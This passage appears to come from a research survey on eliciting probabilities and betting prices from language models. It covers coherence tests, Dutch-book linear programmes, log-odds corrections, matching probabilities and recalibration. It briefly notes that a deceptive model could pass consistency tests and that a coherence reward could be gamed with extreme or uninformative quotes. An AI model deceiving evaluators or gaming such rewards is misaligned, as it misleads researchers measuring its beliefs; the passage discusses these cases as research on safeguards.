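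Yamin and colleagues prove that non-linear decision weights and loss aversion can't explain such a failure. They may change how an agent responds to a probability of 0.30, but the response is the same for all 100 patients. Random variation between contexts is harder to exclude. If a model makes a new forecast each time, its stated probability and its diagnosis reflect different forecasts, and two noisy forecasts together predict the disease better than either does alone.

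The second test checks whether choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With only two actions, a model should buy a ticket at a fixed price more often when it gives the event a higher probability. But the models in this study could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, and deferring may be most common at middling probabilities. Yamin and colleagues therefore gave each action a score for how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The average score of a model's choices should then rise with its stated probability. Since nobody knows the right scores, a computer searches for those that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups of patients as large as possible. If the average still falls between any two neighbouring groups with the best scores, no set of preferences makes the choices consistent with the stated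 probabilities.

They tested four models on diagnoses of heart disease and diabetes and on the causes of fever and crying in children. The table gives averages over the four tasks. The middle columns show how much the squared error in predicting the diagnosis fell when the prediction used the model's action as well as its stated probability.

| Model | Fall in error | 95% interval | Smallest rise in score |
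|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

A separate statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the table shows that the missing information was usually modest. The average score clearly rose with the stated probability in nine combinations. In six others, the smallest rise may have been zero. Only for Llama 4 Scout on fever did the score clearly fall at some point as the stated probability rose.

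Yamin and colleagues show that if a model's choices pass both tests, some approximately rational agent who believed the stated probabilities could have made them. Passing doesn't prove that the model is such an agent, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass. The tests can show that a model's bets are connected to its stated probabilities, but not that its betting prices equal them. For example, a model that buys every ticket priced below half its stated probability would pass both tests, because its choices depend only on that probability and move in the right direction.

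### Training small models to act on their probabilities

Several of the same researchers then trained models to turn a probability into a decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* covers six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The cases come from 20 domains, including loan defaults, student dropout and machine failure. The prompts present each decision in eight ways.

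The trading version is the contract offer from the previous section. In the betting version, a bookmaker offers a bet that the model can take or decline. If the stake is 100 and the net win is 500, the model should bet whenever its probability is at least 100/600, or about 0.17. The same rule applies to a ticket at that price. Other versions describe the choice as insurance, an intervention, a flat fee or a comparison of costs.

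The model states its probability and its decision in the same answer, so it is easy to see when they conflict. Before training, conflicts were common, especially when the model had no room to reason:

| Answer format and models | Conflicting decisions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, all six models | 25–50% | Lower for every model, but still 16–43% on unfamiliar classes of wording |
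| Reasoning first, three smaller models | 15–50% | Several times lower |
| Reasoning first, Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B | 5–8% | Below 2% on familiar wording |

An unfamiliar class is a whole group of related versions, such as betting and trading, that training left out. Three of the models that reasoned first did worse on such classes after training than before. The researchers combined the results for different wordings, so there are no separate error rates for betting and trading, and the models may have handled bets better or worse than insurance.

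Payoffs also changed the stated probabilities. The researchers compared the probability given with each decision to the average from prompts without payoffs. Without reasoning, the two differed by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. Training reduced this to between 0.02 and 0.12. So before training, a probability and a price from the same prompt could agree with each other while both differed from the probability the model gives when there is nothing to buy. This is another reason to ask for the probability and the price in separate contexts.

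The training examples paired the model's own earlier probability with the decision that maximises expected value under it. They did not use actual outcomes, so a model could learn to act consistently on its forecasts even if they were poor. As with scoring-rule training, the trained model's bets give no evidence about how it valued tickets before training.

### What a reversed spread costs

Consistency with a stated probability is only one requirement. A set of bets can also be inconsistent in itself, so that someone who accepts all of them loses money in every outcome. Such a set is a *Dutch book* against the agent, and a reversed spread is the simplest case. Suppose a model would pay 0.46 for a ticket on rain and sell one short for 0.40. A trader buys a ticket from the model and sells it one:

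| Trader's position | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket from the model at 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Sell the model a ticket at 0.46 | −0.54 | 0.46 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The trader doesn't need to predict the weather, and the model loses the full reversed spread. When the model sells tickets it already owns, the trader can do the same thing in sequence by selling the model a ticket for 0.46, buying it back for 0.40, and repeating. If Qwen3-4B traded household goods at the average prices that Tak and colleagues found, it would lose $2.72 each round.

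A model with its earlier sale of the ticket in context may refuse to buy it back for more. In a fresh context it has no record of the sale, so even random variation in its prices can lose it money. Suppose a model buys and sells at the same price, but that price varies between contexts around 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A trader who asks twice, buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one makes 0.056 per pair of trades on average, even though the model has no reversed spread on average.

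A positive spread on every ticket does not rule out a sure loss either. Suppose a model bids 0.36 and asks 0.40 for each of three tickets, on a home win, a draw and an away win. A trader can sell the model all three for 1.08 and will pay out exactly 1. We have to consider all the prices together to find every such opportunity.

### Finding the largest sure profit

Andrews and Sarkar turned this search into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. They treat each stated probability as a price at which the model would both buy and sell. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The trader chooses a stake kᵢ on each event, which is positive for tickets bought from the model and negative for tickets sold to it. The profit in outcome j is

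Σᵢ kᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The trader wants the largest v such that this profit is at least v in every outcome. Without a limit on the stakes, any sure profit could grow forever, so the sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1:

maximise v, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ v for every j, and Σᵢ |kᵢ| ≤ 1.

The result is the guaranteed profit per unit staked. It is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. It also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make them coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change it makes to any one probability.

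In their worked example, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two ranges together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. The trader stakes one-third on each event, buying the tickets on the two narrow ranges and selling the ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel in every outcome, which leaves

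(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 ≈ 0.0111.

Raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the largest by the same amount makes them coherent.

The prompt listed 60 past returns, and the three probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model probably counted the returns in each range, in a separate session each time, and miscounted by two. If so, this sure loss came from an arithmetic error rather than from the model's attitude to risk.

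The method extends to separate buying and selling prices. If the trader must buy from the model at its selling prices and sell to it at its buying prices, the trader has no sure profit if and only if some probability distribution gives every event a probability between its two prices. If the model buys at m below each stated probability and sells at m above it, the guaranteed profit per unit staked falls by m, or to zero if it was less than m. In the stock example, a margin of 0.0111 on each side would be enough to eliminate the guaranteed profit. A spread can therefore be a sensible precaution when a model's probabilities may not add up.

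### Fifteen models and 14 events

In their main experiment, Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked 15 models about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of those ranges. They did this for 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and asked each question in a separate session.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent. A trader betting against it could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, and could guarantee at least 0.01 in only 6 of the 100 cases. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.1994 for the trader. On average, at least one of its 14 probabilities would have to change by about 0.20 to make the set coherent. A margin of 0.03 on each side, as in the rain quotes of 0.40 and 0.46, would more than offset GPT-OSS-120B's average loss but would leave Mistral losing about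 0.17.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected GPT-OSS-120B. Its guaranteed profit fell when the prompt stated how many of the past returns lay in each range, and rose sharply when the prompt told it to count them itself and then adjust the result. Both changes fit the miscounting explanation. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. A headline might well lead the model to form a new judgment in each session and rely less on the common data. Details irrelevant to returns could raise the profit about tenfold.

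Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced larger profits. Part of the increase is automatic, because each extra event gives the trader another bet to choose from and cannot lower the largest sure profit. But Andrews and Sarkar found that closer logical connections came with more incoherence even when they kept the number of events the same.

They also put all 14 questions in one prompt. The model can then make its numbers consistent as it writes them, just as it can when it gives two prices in one answer, so a guaranteed profit near zero would not show that its answers to separate users agree.

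### Coherence, accuracy and training

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Among the 15 models, those with more coherent probabilities tended to make better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the differences in accuracy were small, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100. Some of the models may also have seen the returns in their training data, which would improve their accuracy without any skill at forecasting.

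Making incoherent probabilities coherent can make them more accurate whatever the outcome, but the gain may be very small. In the stock example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 reduces the sum of their squared errors by only 0.0004 in every possible outcome, from a starting value of at least 0.5. Even a model that a trader could exploit repeatedly may therefore gain little accuracy from becoming coherent.

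Researchers could also train models to leave a trader no sure profit, an idea that Andrews and Sarkar credit to an earlier 2026 paper by Andrews. During training, researchers could ask a model related questions in separate contexts, solve the linear programme, and subtract the guaranteed profit from the model's reward. The trader's stakes show how to change each answer, because a small increase in pᵢ changes the profit by −kᵢ times that increase. In the stock example, raising 0.4000 by 0.003 would lower the profit by 0.001. This method doesn't need outcomes, so researchers could use questions about events that are years away.

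This reward would be unsafe on its own, since a model could earn the maximum by always assigning probability 1 to one outcome. It would need a second reward for accuracy, such as a scoring rule. Separate buying and selling prices would make the reward even easier to exploit. A model that offers to buy every ticket at 0 and sell it at 1 can never suffer a sure loss, and its prices reveal nothing about its probabilities. The random-price rule for two quotes would discourage this, because the model would miss every profitable trade.

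## Turning two quotes into one probability

Several formulas can turn quotes of 0.40 and 0.46 for rain into a single probability, but each removes only some distortions. The simplest use just the two quotes, while those that remove more distortions require asking the model more questions or having a record of past outcomes.

### Averaging the two prices

The plain average of the quotes is 0.43. The alternative is to average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability, which gives the *log-odds midpoint* m:

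ln(m/(1 − m)) = ½[ln(b/(1 − b)) + ln(s/(1 − s))].

The log-odds of the rain quotes average −0.28, so m is 0.43, the same as the plain average. Near 0 and 1, the two averages can be far apart. For example, Leamer's bid of 0.00001 and ask of 0.02 have a plain average of 0.01 but a log-odds midpoint of 0.00045.

If an agent is loss-averse but weights probabilities linearly, the log-odds midpoint recovers its probability exactly. An agent with probability p and loss-aversion coefficient λ buys at odds of o/λ and sells short at odds of λo, where o is p/(1 − p). In log-odds, one quote is ln λ too low and the other is ln λ too high, so λ cancels in the average and the researcher doesn't need to know it. With p = 0.1 and λ = 2.25, the quotes are 0.047 and 0.200. Their log-odds are −3.01 and −1.39, which average to −2.20, or a probability of 0.100. The plain average of the quotes is 0.124.

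Other agents with a probability of 0.1 give different results:

| Cause of the distortion | Buying price | Selling price | Plain average | Log-odds midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, λ = 2.25 | 0.047 | 0.200 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| Curved utility, A = 1 | 0.065 | 0.159 | 0.112 | 0.103 |
| Fixed margin of 0.04 on each side | 0.060 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| Rank-dependent weights | 0.186 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.233 |
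| Loss aversion and non-linear weights | 0.104 | 0.371 | 0.237 | 0.207 |
| Configural weighting (owned-ticket sale) | 0.089 | 0.272 | 0.180 | 0.160 |

The plain average is exact for a dealer who adds and subtracts the same margin. With curved utility, the approximate prices are also equally far from p, so their average is p. But if the agent's risk aversion A is the same at every level of wealth, the next term of the expansion puts the plain average too close to 0.5 by about A²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)/6. The log-odds midpoint is off by only a quarter of that.

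In the last three rows, neither average comes close to 0.1. Non-linear weights move both quotes in the same direction, and when both are too high, any average of them is too high as well. With configural weighting, the midpoint can also be too low. At a probability of 0.5, the fitted model's prices are 0.21 and 0.50, so their midpoint is below 0.5.

The log-odds midpoint is also sensitive to rounding. If a model bids 0.01 for an outsider and asks 0.05, the midpoint is 0.023. With the same ask, a bid of 0.001 lowers the midpoint to 0.007, and with a bid of 0 the midpoint is undefined. For unlikely events, a ticket that pays 1,000 points lets the model quote finer prices than one that pays $1.

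### Correcting with known-chance tickets

An agent with both loss aversion and Tversky and Kahneman's weights buys at odds of o^γ/λ and sells short at odds of λo^γ. The midpoint removes λ again, but its log-odds are γ ln o instead of ln o. To recover the probability, we have to divide by γ:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (1/γ) ln(m/(1 − m)).

The quotes of 0.104 and 0.371 in the table have log-odds of −2.15 and −0.53, which average −1.34, so the midpoint is 0.21. Dividing −1.34 by a γ of 0.61 gives log-odds of −2.20, which is a probability of 0.10.

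The two quotes alone don't determine γ. An agent with linear weights and a probability of 0.207 would give the same pair, and so would one with a γ of 0.8 and a probability of 0.158. All three agents have the same λ, because the spread in log-odds is 2 ln λ whatever the other values are.

Tickets with a known chance of winning supply the missing information. The researcher asks for both prices at several stated chances, calculates each midpoint, and fits a straight line:

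ln(m/(1 − m)) = c + γ ln(p/(1 − p)).

The intercept c allows for a general tendency to price tickets too high or too low, as in configural weighting. In this invented example, a model prices five such tickets:

| Stated chance | Buying price | Short-sale price | Log-odds midpoint | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.229 | 0.198 |
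| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.736 | 0.802 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.906 | 0.950 |

The fitted line has γ ≈ 0.80 and c ≈ −0.09. If the same model's quotes for rain are 0.40 and 0.46, their midpoint is 0.43, which has log-odds of −0.28. Subtracting c and dividing by γ gives −0.23, or a probability of 0.44.

The correction does not depend much on having the right theory of the agent. A rank-dependent agent with Tversky and Kahneman's weights doesn't follow the formula above, but for chances between 0.01 and 0.99, the log-odds of its midpoints are still 0.53 to 0.56 times the true log-odds. Dividing the midpoint's log-odds by 0.55 would give an estimate of 0.103 for a true chance of 0.1.

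Economists developed this method for people's reported probabilities. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, used a scoring rule to pay participants for judging whether a series of coin tosses came from a biased coin. The participants then chose between pairs of payoffs from the same rule at nine known chances, which showed what each would report for a given probability. One participant's choices corresponded to a report of 62.5% when the chance was 60% and 77.5% when it was 70%. A report of 70% is halfway between the two, so Sonnemans and Offerman interpreted it as a belief of 65%. This interpolation needs no formula for the weights, but it fails when a participant's reports decrease as the known chance rises. Sonnemans and Offerman had to exclude three of the 21 participants for that reason.

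Only two participants chose exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, but the correction changed reports by just 3.6 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction, and moved the mean report from 60.8% to 60.3%.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, extended the approach to modern theories of risk, including those with non-linear weights. Participants judged 100 statements about past stock prices and 20 about the roll of two ten-sided dice, such as "the outcome is in the range 01–25". Offerman and colleagues removed the term "probability judgment" from one group's instructions and asked instead for "a number" with certain payoffs attached. Researchers could do the same with a language model to make it less likely to copy the stated chance.

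Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, describe a limit to correcting a single report. Suppose a rank-dependent agent weights rain at 0.45 when rain is the better outcome, and no rain at 0.40 when no rain is the better outcome. Under the quadratic scoring rule, its best report is 0.50. Many other pairs of weights below one half lead to the same report, so no correction can recover the weights from it. This is a reason to ask for two prices, because the same agent would buy at 0.45 and sell short at 0.60, and these prices change whenever its weights do.

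Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, proves a related result for any number of outcomes. Even if the scoring rule compensates for a rank-dependent agent's curved utility, the agent reports its decision weights instead of its beliefs. A researcher can infer the weighting function from the agent's reports on known probabilities, then use it to recover the beliefs from the weights.

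The main risk with language models is that they price the two kinds of ticket by different methods. A model may price a known-chance ticket at its exact expected value by multiplying the prize by the stated chance, then price the rain ticket some other way. The regression would then give γ = 1 and c = 0, and the "corrected" rain price would keep all of its distortion. This is a real possibility, since Tak and colleagues found that some models treated stated chances almost linearly but nearly always avoided an urn with unknown contents.

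Comparing spreads gives a partial test. In the invented example, the known-chance quotes are about 0.34 apart in log-odds on average, and the rain quotes are 0.25 apart. If the rain quotes were 1.5 apart, the model's treatment of known chances could not fully explain the gap. But similar spreads do not prove that γ is the same for both, because γ doesn't affect the spread.

### Matching probabilities

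A matching probability removes the need to estimate the weights. Let q be the share of red balls at which the model is indifferent between a ticket on rain and a draw from an urn, where rain and a red ball win the same prize. If the model has a utility function u and a weighting function w, then

w(q)u(1) + [1 − w(q)]u(0) = w(p)u(1) + [1 − w(p)]u(0).

The utilities are the same on both sides, so w(q) = w(p), and q = p for any w that rises with the probability. Loss aversion has no effect because neither option involves paying anything. Haggling shouldn't matter either, since the model never names a price. A general reluctance to bet applies to both options, so it shouldn't favor either one.

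Hao and Houser (2011) tested two payment rules for this method that Edi Karni had proposed in 2009. In the simpler, "declarative" rule, the agent names q and the researcher draws a random chance r. If r is at least q, the agent gets a lottery with a chance r of winning, and otherwise it gets the ticket. When r is uniform between 0 and 1, the agent's overall chance of winning is

qp + (1 − q²)/2,

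which is highest at q = p. The argument resembles the one for the random-price rule, but any agent that prefers a higher overall chance of the prize will name p, whether or not it maximises expected utility. For example, the agent that squares its chances should be honest here, although it should misstate its price under the random-price rule.

Karni's other rule, the "clock", raises the known chance step by step until the participant switches to the lottery. Hao and Houser found that it elicited beliefs more accurately than the declarative rule when enough participants were naive about the incentives. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a series of accept-or-reject choices, each in a fresh context.

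The equation for the matching probability fails if the agent uses different weights for known and unknown chances. A model that gives less weight to unknown chances might match rain with an urn containing 38 red balls out of 100, and no rain with an urn containing 52, even though its probability of rain is 43%. The two matching probabilities add up to 0.90, whereas they would add up to 1 if the same weights applied to both kinds of chance. The researcher should always ask about not-E as well as E to check this sum.

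When the two answers sum to less than 1 because the model takes the same amount off each, we can recover the probability of rain by averaging the answer for rain with 1 minus the answer for no rain. If the answers are 0.38 for rain and 0.52 for no rain, we average 0.38 and 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 to get 0.43.

A sum of 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because a model might pull every unknown chance towards one half. For example, it could match an event of probability 0.10 with 0.18 and its complement with 0.82, which still sum to 1. A researcher needs at least three mutually exclusive events to detect this. In 2018, Aurélien Baillon and co-authors published a method that compares the average matching probability of three single events with the average for the three pairs of those events.

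Suppose a matching probability has the form σp + τ. The three single events have an average probability of one-third and the pairs two-thirds, so the two averages differ by σ/3. In an invented football match, the model's matching probabilities are:

| Result | Matching probability of the result | Matching probability of either other result |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Draw | 0.29 | 0.61 |
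| Away win | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.583 |

The difference is 0.267, so σ is 0.80. The first average is σ/3 + τ, so τ is 0.05. The model's probability for a home win is therefore (0.41 − 0.05)/0.80 = 0.45. The calculation requires no prior knowledge of the model's beliefs, but it assumes that matching probability is a linear function of belief.

People may also care about more than the prize. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports that non-monetary motives, including a desire for control, distort matching probabilities by a sizable amount. A model could likewise favour tickets on its own answers over draws from an urn. The check on complements may miss this preference, because the model could price the ticket on being right too high and the ticket on being wrong too low by the same amount.

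### Payment in chances of a prize

Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize also removes the effect of curved utility. Under the *binarized scoring rule*, an agent that reports q wins with probability 1 − (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 0.30 gives a 51% chance of the prize if it rains and a 91% chance if it stays dry. If the agent thinks rain is 30% likely, its overall chance is 0.79, and any other report lowers that chance by the square of its difference from 0.30. Only two payments are possible, so the curvature of utility between them doesn't matter. Sandroni and Shmaya describe the general principle, which gives experts a reason to be truthful even when nobody knows their attitudes to risk.

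The same change works for buying and selling prices. The prompt can give the model a 50% chance of a prize and let it trade percentage points of that chance. A ticket might add 20 points if it rains, and the model's buying price is the most points it would give up for the ticket. An expected-utility maximiser that assigns rain a probability p would give up at most 20p points, whatever its utility function. An agent that treats a fall in its chances as a loss could still set a selling price above its buying price.

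Pęski and Stewart trace the binarized rule to Smith (1961) and credit Hossain and Okui (2013) with popularizing it. The evidence on whether it works is mixed. Sonnemans and Offerman cite a study by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) which suggests that paying people in chances to win a prize does not make them behave as if they were risk-neutral. In an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) that used the rule, people reported more accurately when they were not given the payment details. So even if the rule is sound for an ideal agent, describing it in full can make real answers worse. Language models don't receive the prize anyway, so matching probabilities, which need only a simple comparison, seem a better choice.

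### Recalibrating on resolved questions

A forecaster may not care why a model's prices are wrong. If enough past events have resolved, the forecaster can fit a curve from prices to outcomes. *Platt scaling* does this with a logistic regression. Applied to the log-odds midpoint, it gives a corrected forecast p̂ with

ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = a ln(m/(1 − m)) + d.

This has the same form as the known-chance correction, with a in place of 1/γ, but a and d are estimated from actual outcomes, while γ and c are estimated from how the model prices stated chances. Fitting separate coefficients for the buying and short-sale prices can also show which of the two is more informative.

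*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular curve and requires only that the corrected probability never falls as the price rises. Suppose 25% of the events priced at 0.20 happened, but only 21% of an equal number priced at 0.30. The method merges the two groups and assigns 23% to both. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the forecasts, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. The choice between the two methods may hardly matter with thousands of questions. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), they had Brier scores of 0.0756 and 0.0757 on 4,974 questions, though the probabilities did not come from a language model.

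Recalibration can produce good forecasts without revealing that a model's beliefs and prices are both wrong. Suppose a model acts on a probability of 0.10 for each of many events, 21% of which happen, and its non-linear probability weights raise the midpoint of its quotes to 0.21. The pricing error cancels the error in belief, so Platt scaling would leave the midpoint unchanged. A forecaster can use that midpoint, but a researcher who took it for the model's belief would overestimate that belief by a factor of about two.

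The researcher can separate the errors by applying the known-chance correction first and Platt scaling second. In this example, the first step turns 0.21 into 0.10, and the second shows that events the model considers 10% likely happen 21% of the time. This works only to the extent that the model prices events as it prices known chances.

Published results show that recalibrating stated probabilities can help but can also transfer badly. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, but lowered those of three models trained for the task by at most 0.007. The models' ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones barely changed, as expected from a correction that only stretches or shifts the scale, so recalibration can't fix prices that rank events badly.

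Language models often give probabilities too close to 0.5, so some forecasting systems multiply the log-odds by a constant above 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses √3 (about 1.73), which turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.90 into 0.98. The best value on its own benchmark was 2.27, but the paper kept √3 to avoid overfitting to those questions.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same constant made another system worse, raising its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also raised the squared error in the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should be 1, by 61%. Scaling can increase this error because it magnifies small inconsistencies near 0.5. If a model gives 0.60 to an event and 0.50 to its opposite, the sum is 0.10 too high before scaling and 0.17 too high afterwards.

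Using a constant from someone else's system is therefore risky, and even a correction fitted to the right model may not suit every question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate offset for each of nine question sources and shrinks the offsets towards zero so that small sources don't get extreme corrections. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) fits curves to 23 million trades on American sports at Kalshi. Prices were close to calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not in the last ten minutes, when hockey contracts priced at 0.40 almost never won. The correction needed for a model's prices could similarly differ between events a week away and events a year away.

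The amount of data also limits recalibration. If the log-odds of the midpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5, a fit to 150 resolved questions estimates the slope with a standard error of about 0.18. The system in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* leaves its outside forecasts unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. The questions used to fit the recalibration must also be separate from those used to test it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its calibration results may be optimistic, because forecasts of the same question on other dates could remain in the fitting data.

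### Telling the model to maximise expected points

The easiest correction is to tell the model in the prompt that the ticket pays 100 points, that only the expected number of points matters, and that it should name the price at which it is indifferent. A model that follows this instruction has linear utility and linear probability weights and does not haggle, so its buying and selling prices both equal its probability in percent.

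Known-chance tickets can show whether the model complies, because every price should equal the stated chance if it does. Compliance is harder to confirm for events. Pal and colleagues gave their models an explicit linear goal, but the models still often bet against the side favoured by their own stated probabilities.

Telling a model to maximise points has drawbacks even if the model complies perfectly. A model with room to reason will probably just repeat its estimate as a price, which adds little to what a direct question would give. The instruction also replaces the preferences that a researcher may have wanted to study. For example, a model that quotes 0.43 for both buying and selling under this instruction may still refuse to buy at 0.41 when a user asks for help with a real bet.

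Asking for prices both with and without the instruction therefore helps identify the source of the spread. If the rain quotes are 0.40 and 0.46 without the instruction and both 0.43 with it, the original spread probably came from the model's default caution or habits. If the spread remains with the instruction, but tickets with known chances have none, it more likely reflects uncertainty about the probability itself.

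### When to report an interval

An interval is the better report when the model's quotes on an event are much further apart than its quotes on known-chance tickets. Let h be half the average spread on known-chance tickets, in log-odds. Adding h to the log-odds of the buying price and subtracting it from those of the short-sale price removes the usual spread. Each result can then go through the known-chance correction:

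lower end: [ln(b/(1 − b)) + h − c]/γ

upper end: [ln(s/(1 − s)) − h − c]/γ

In the invented example, h is 0.17. If the model quoted 0.25 and 0.60 for a merger, the corrected interval would run from 0.26 to 0.60, and a single figure of 0.42 would leave out most of the information in the quotes. For the rain quotes, the formula gives a lower end of 0.46 and an upper end of 0.43, which cross because the spread is smaller than usual. There is therefore no sign of an imprecise belief, and a single probability of 0.44 is enough.

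Singh and colleagues point out that when the interval is wide, the right single number to use depends on the user's decision rule. Someone deciding whether to insure against the merger might use 0.60, while someone ranking fifty mergers by likelihood might use the middle of the interval. Reporting the interval leaves that choice to the user.

A reversed spread, where the buying price is above the selling price, doesn't describe an interval of beliefs. If tickets with known chances also have a reversed spread, the model is probably generous, and the log-odds midpoint removes generosity the same way it removes loss aversion, with λ below 1. If only the event has a reversed spread, the researcher should collect more samples before reporting anything.

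### A protocol for both goals

The following procedure is for researchers who want the probability a model acts on and for forecasters who want accurate numbers. Its first five steps don't require outcome data.

1. Write a resolution rule for each event and its complement, and fix one prize for every ticket. Leave market prices out of the prompt. When Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, added the market's probability to the text they gave GPT-5.1, its Brier score improved from 0.199 to 0.167, so the model clearly used the number. If the prompt offers the ticket at a price, it should say that the price was drawn at random.

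2. In separate contexts with the same background information, ask for the probability of E, the buying price of E, the short-sale price of E and the buying price of not-E. Take at least 20 samples of each where the model's answers vary, and use the medians. Record refusals separately.

3. Compare the short-sale price of E with 1 minus the buying price of not-E. The two describe the same bet, so a clear difference means that the wording affects the price. In that case, use the two buying prices, which at least share a wording, and report the difference.

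4. Ask for the same prices on known-chance tickets at about nine chances between 0.02 and 0.98, with the same wording and the same room to reason. Fit γ, c and h. This step is necessary only once for each model and prompt.

5. Calculate the log-odds midpoint for each event, subtract c and divide by γ. Report an interval if the event's spread is clearly wider than the known-chance spread. For some of the events, find matching probabilities for E and not-E as well. If these add up to 1 but disagree with the corrected midpoint, the known-chance correction probably does not carry over to events.

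6. Once the events have resolved, sort them by date. Fit Platt scaling on the earlier ones and calculate Brier scores on the later ones for the stated probability, the plain average, the log-odds midpoint and the corrected midpoint. Recalibrate the stated probability too, and give it as many samples as the prices received in total. Otherwise the prices could win merely because they had more averaging or a better-fitted scale.

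The last step needs many events. Suppose the events have probabilities near one half, and one method gives those probabilities exactly while another is off by 0.05. The first method's Brier score is better by only 0.0025 on average, while the difference on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.05. About 1,600 independent events would have to resolve before the expected advantage reached two standard errors. With fewer events, similar scores for the prices and the stated probability are weak evidence that the two are equally good, but the stated probability takes much less work to collect.
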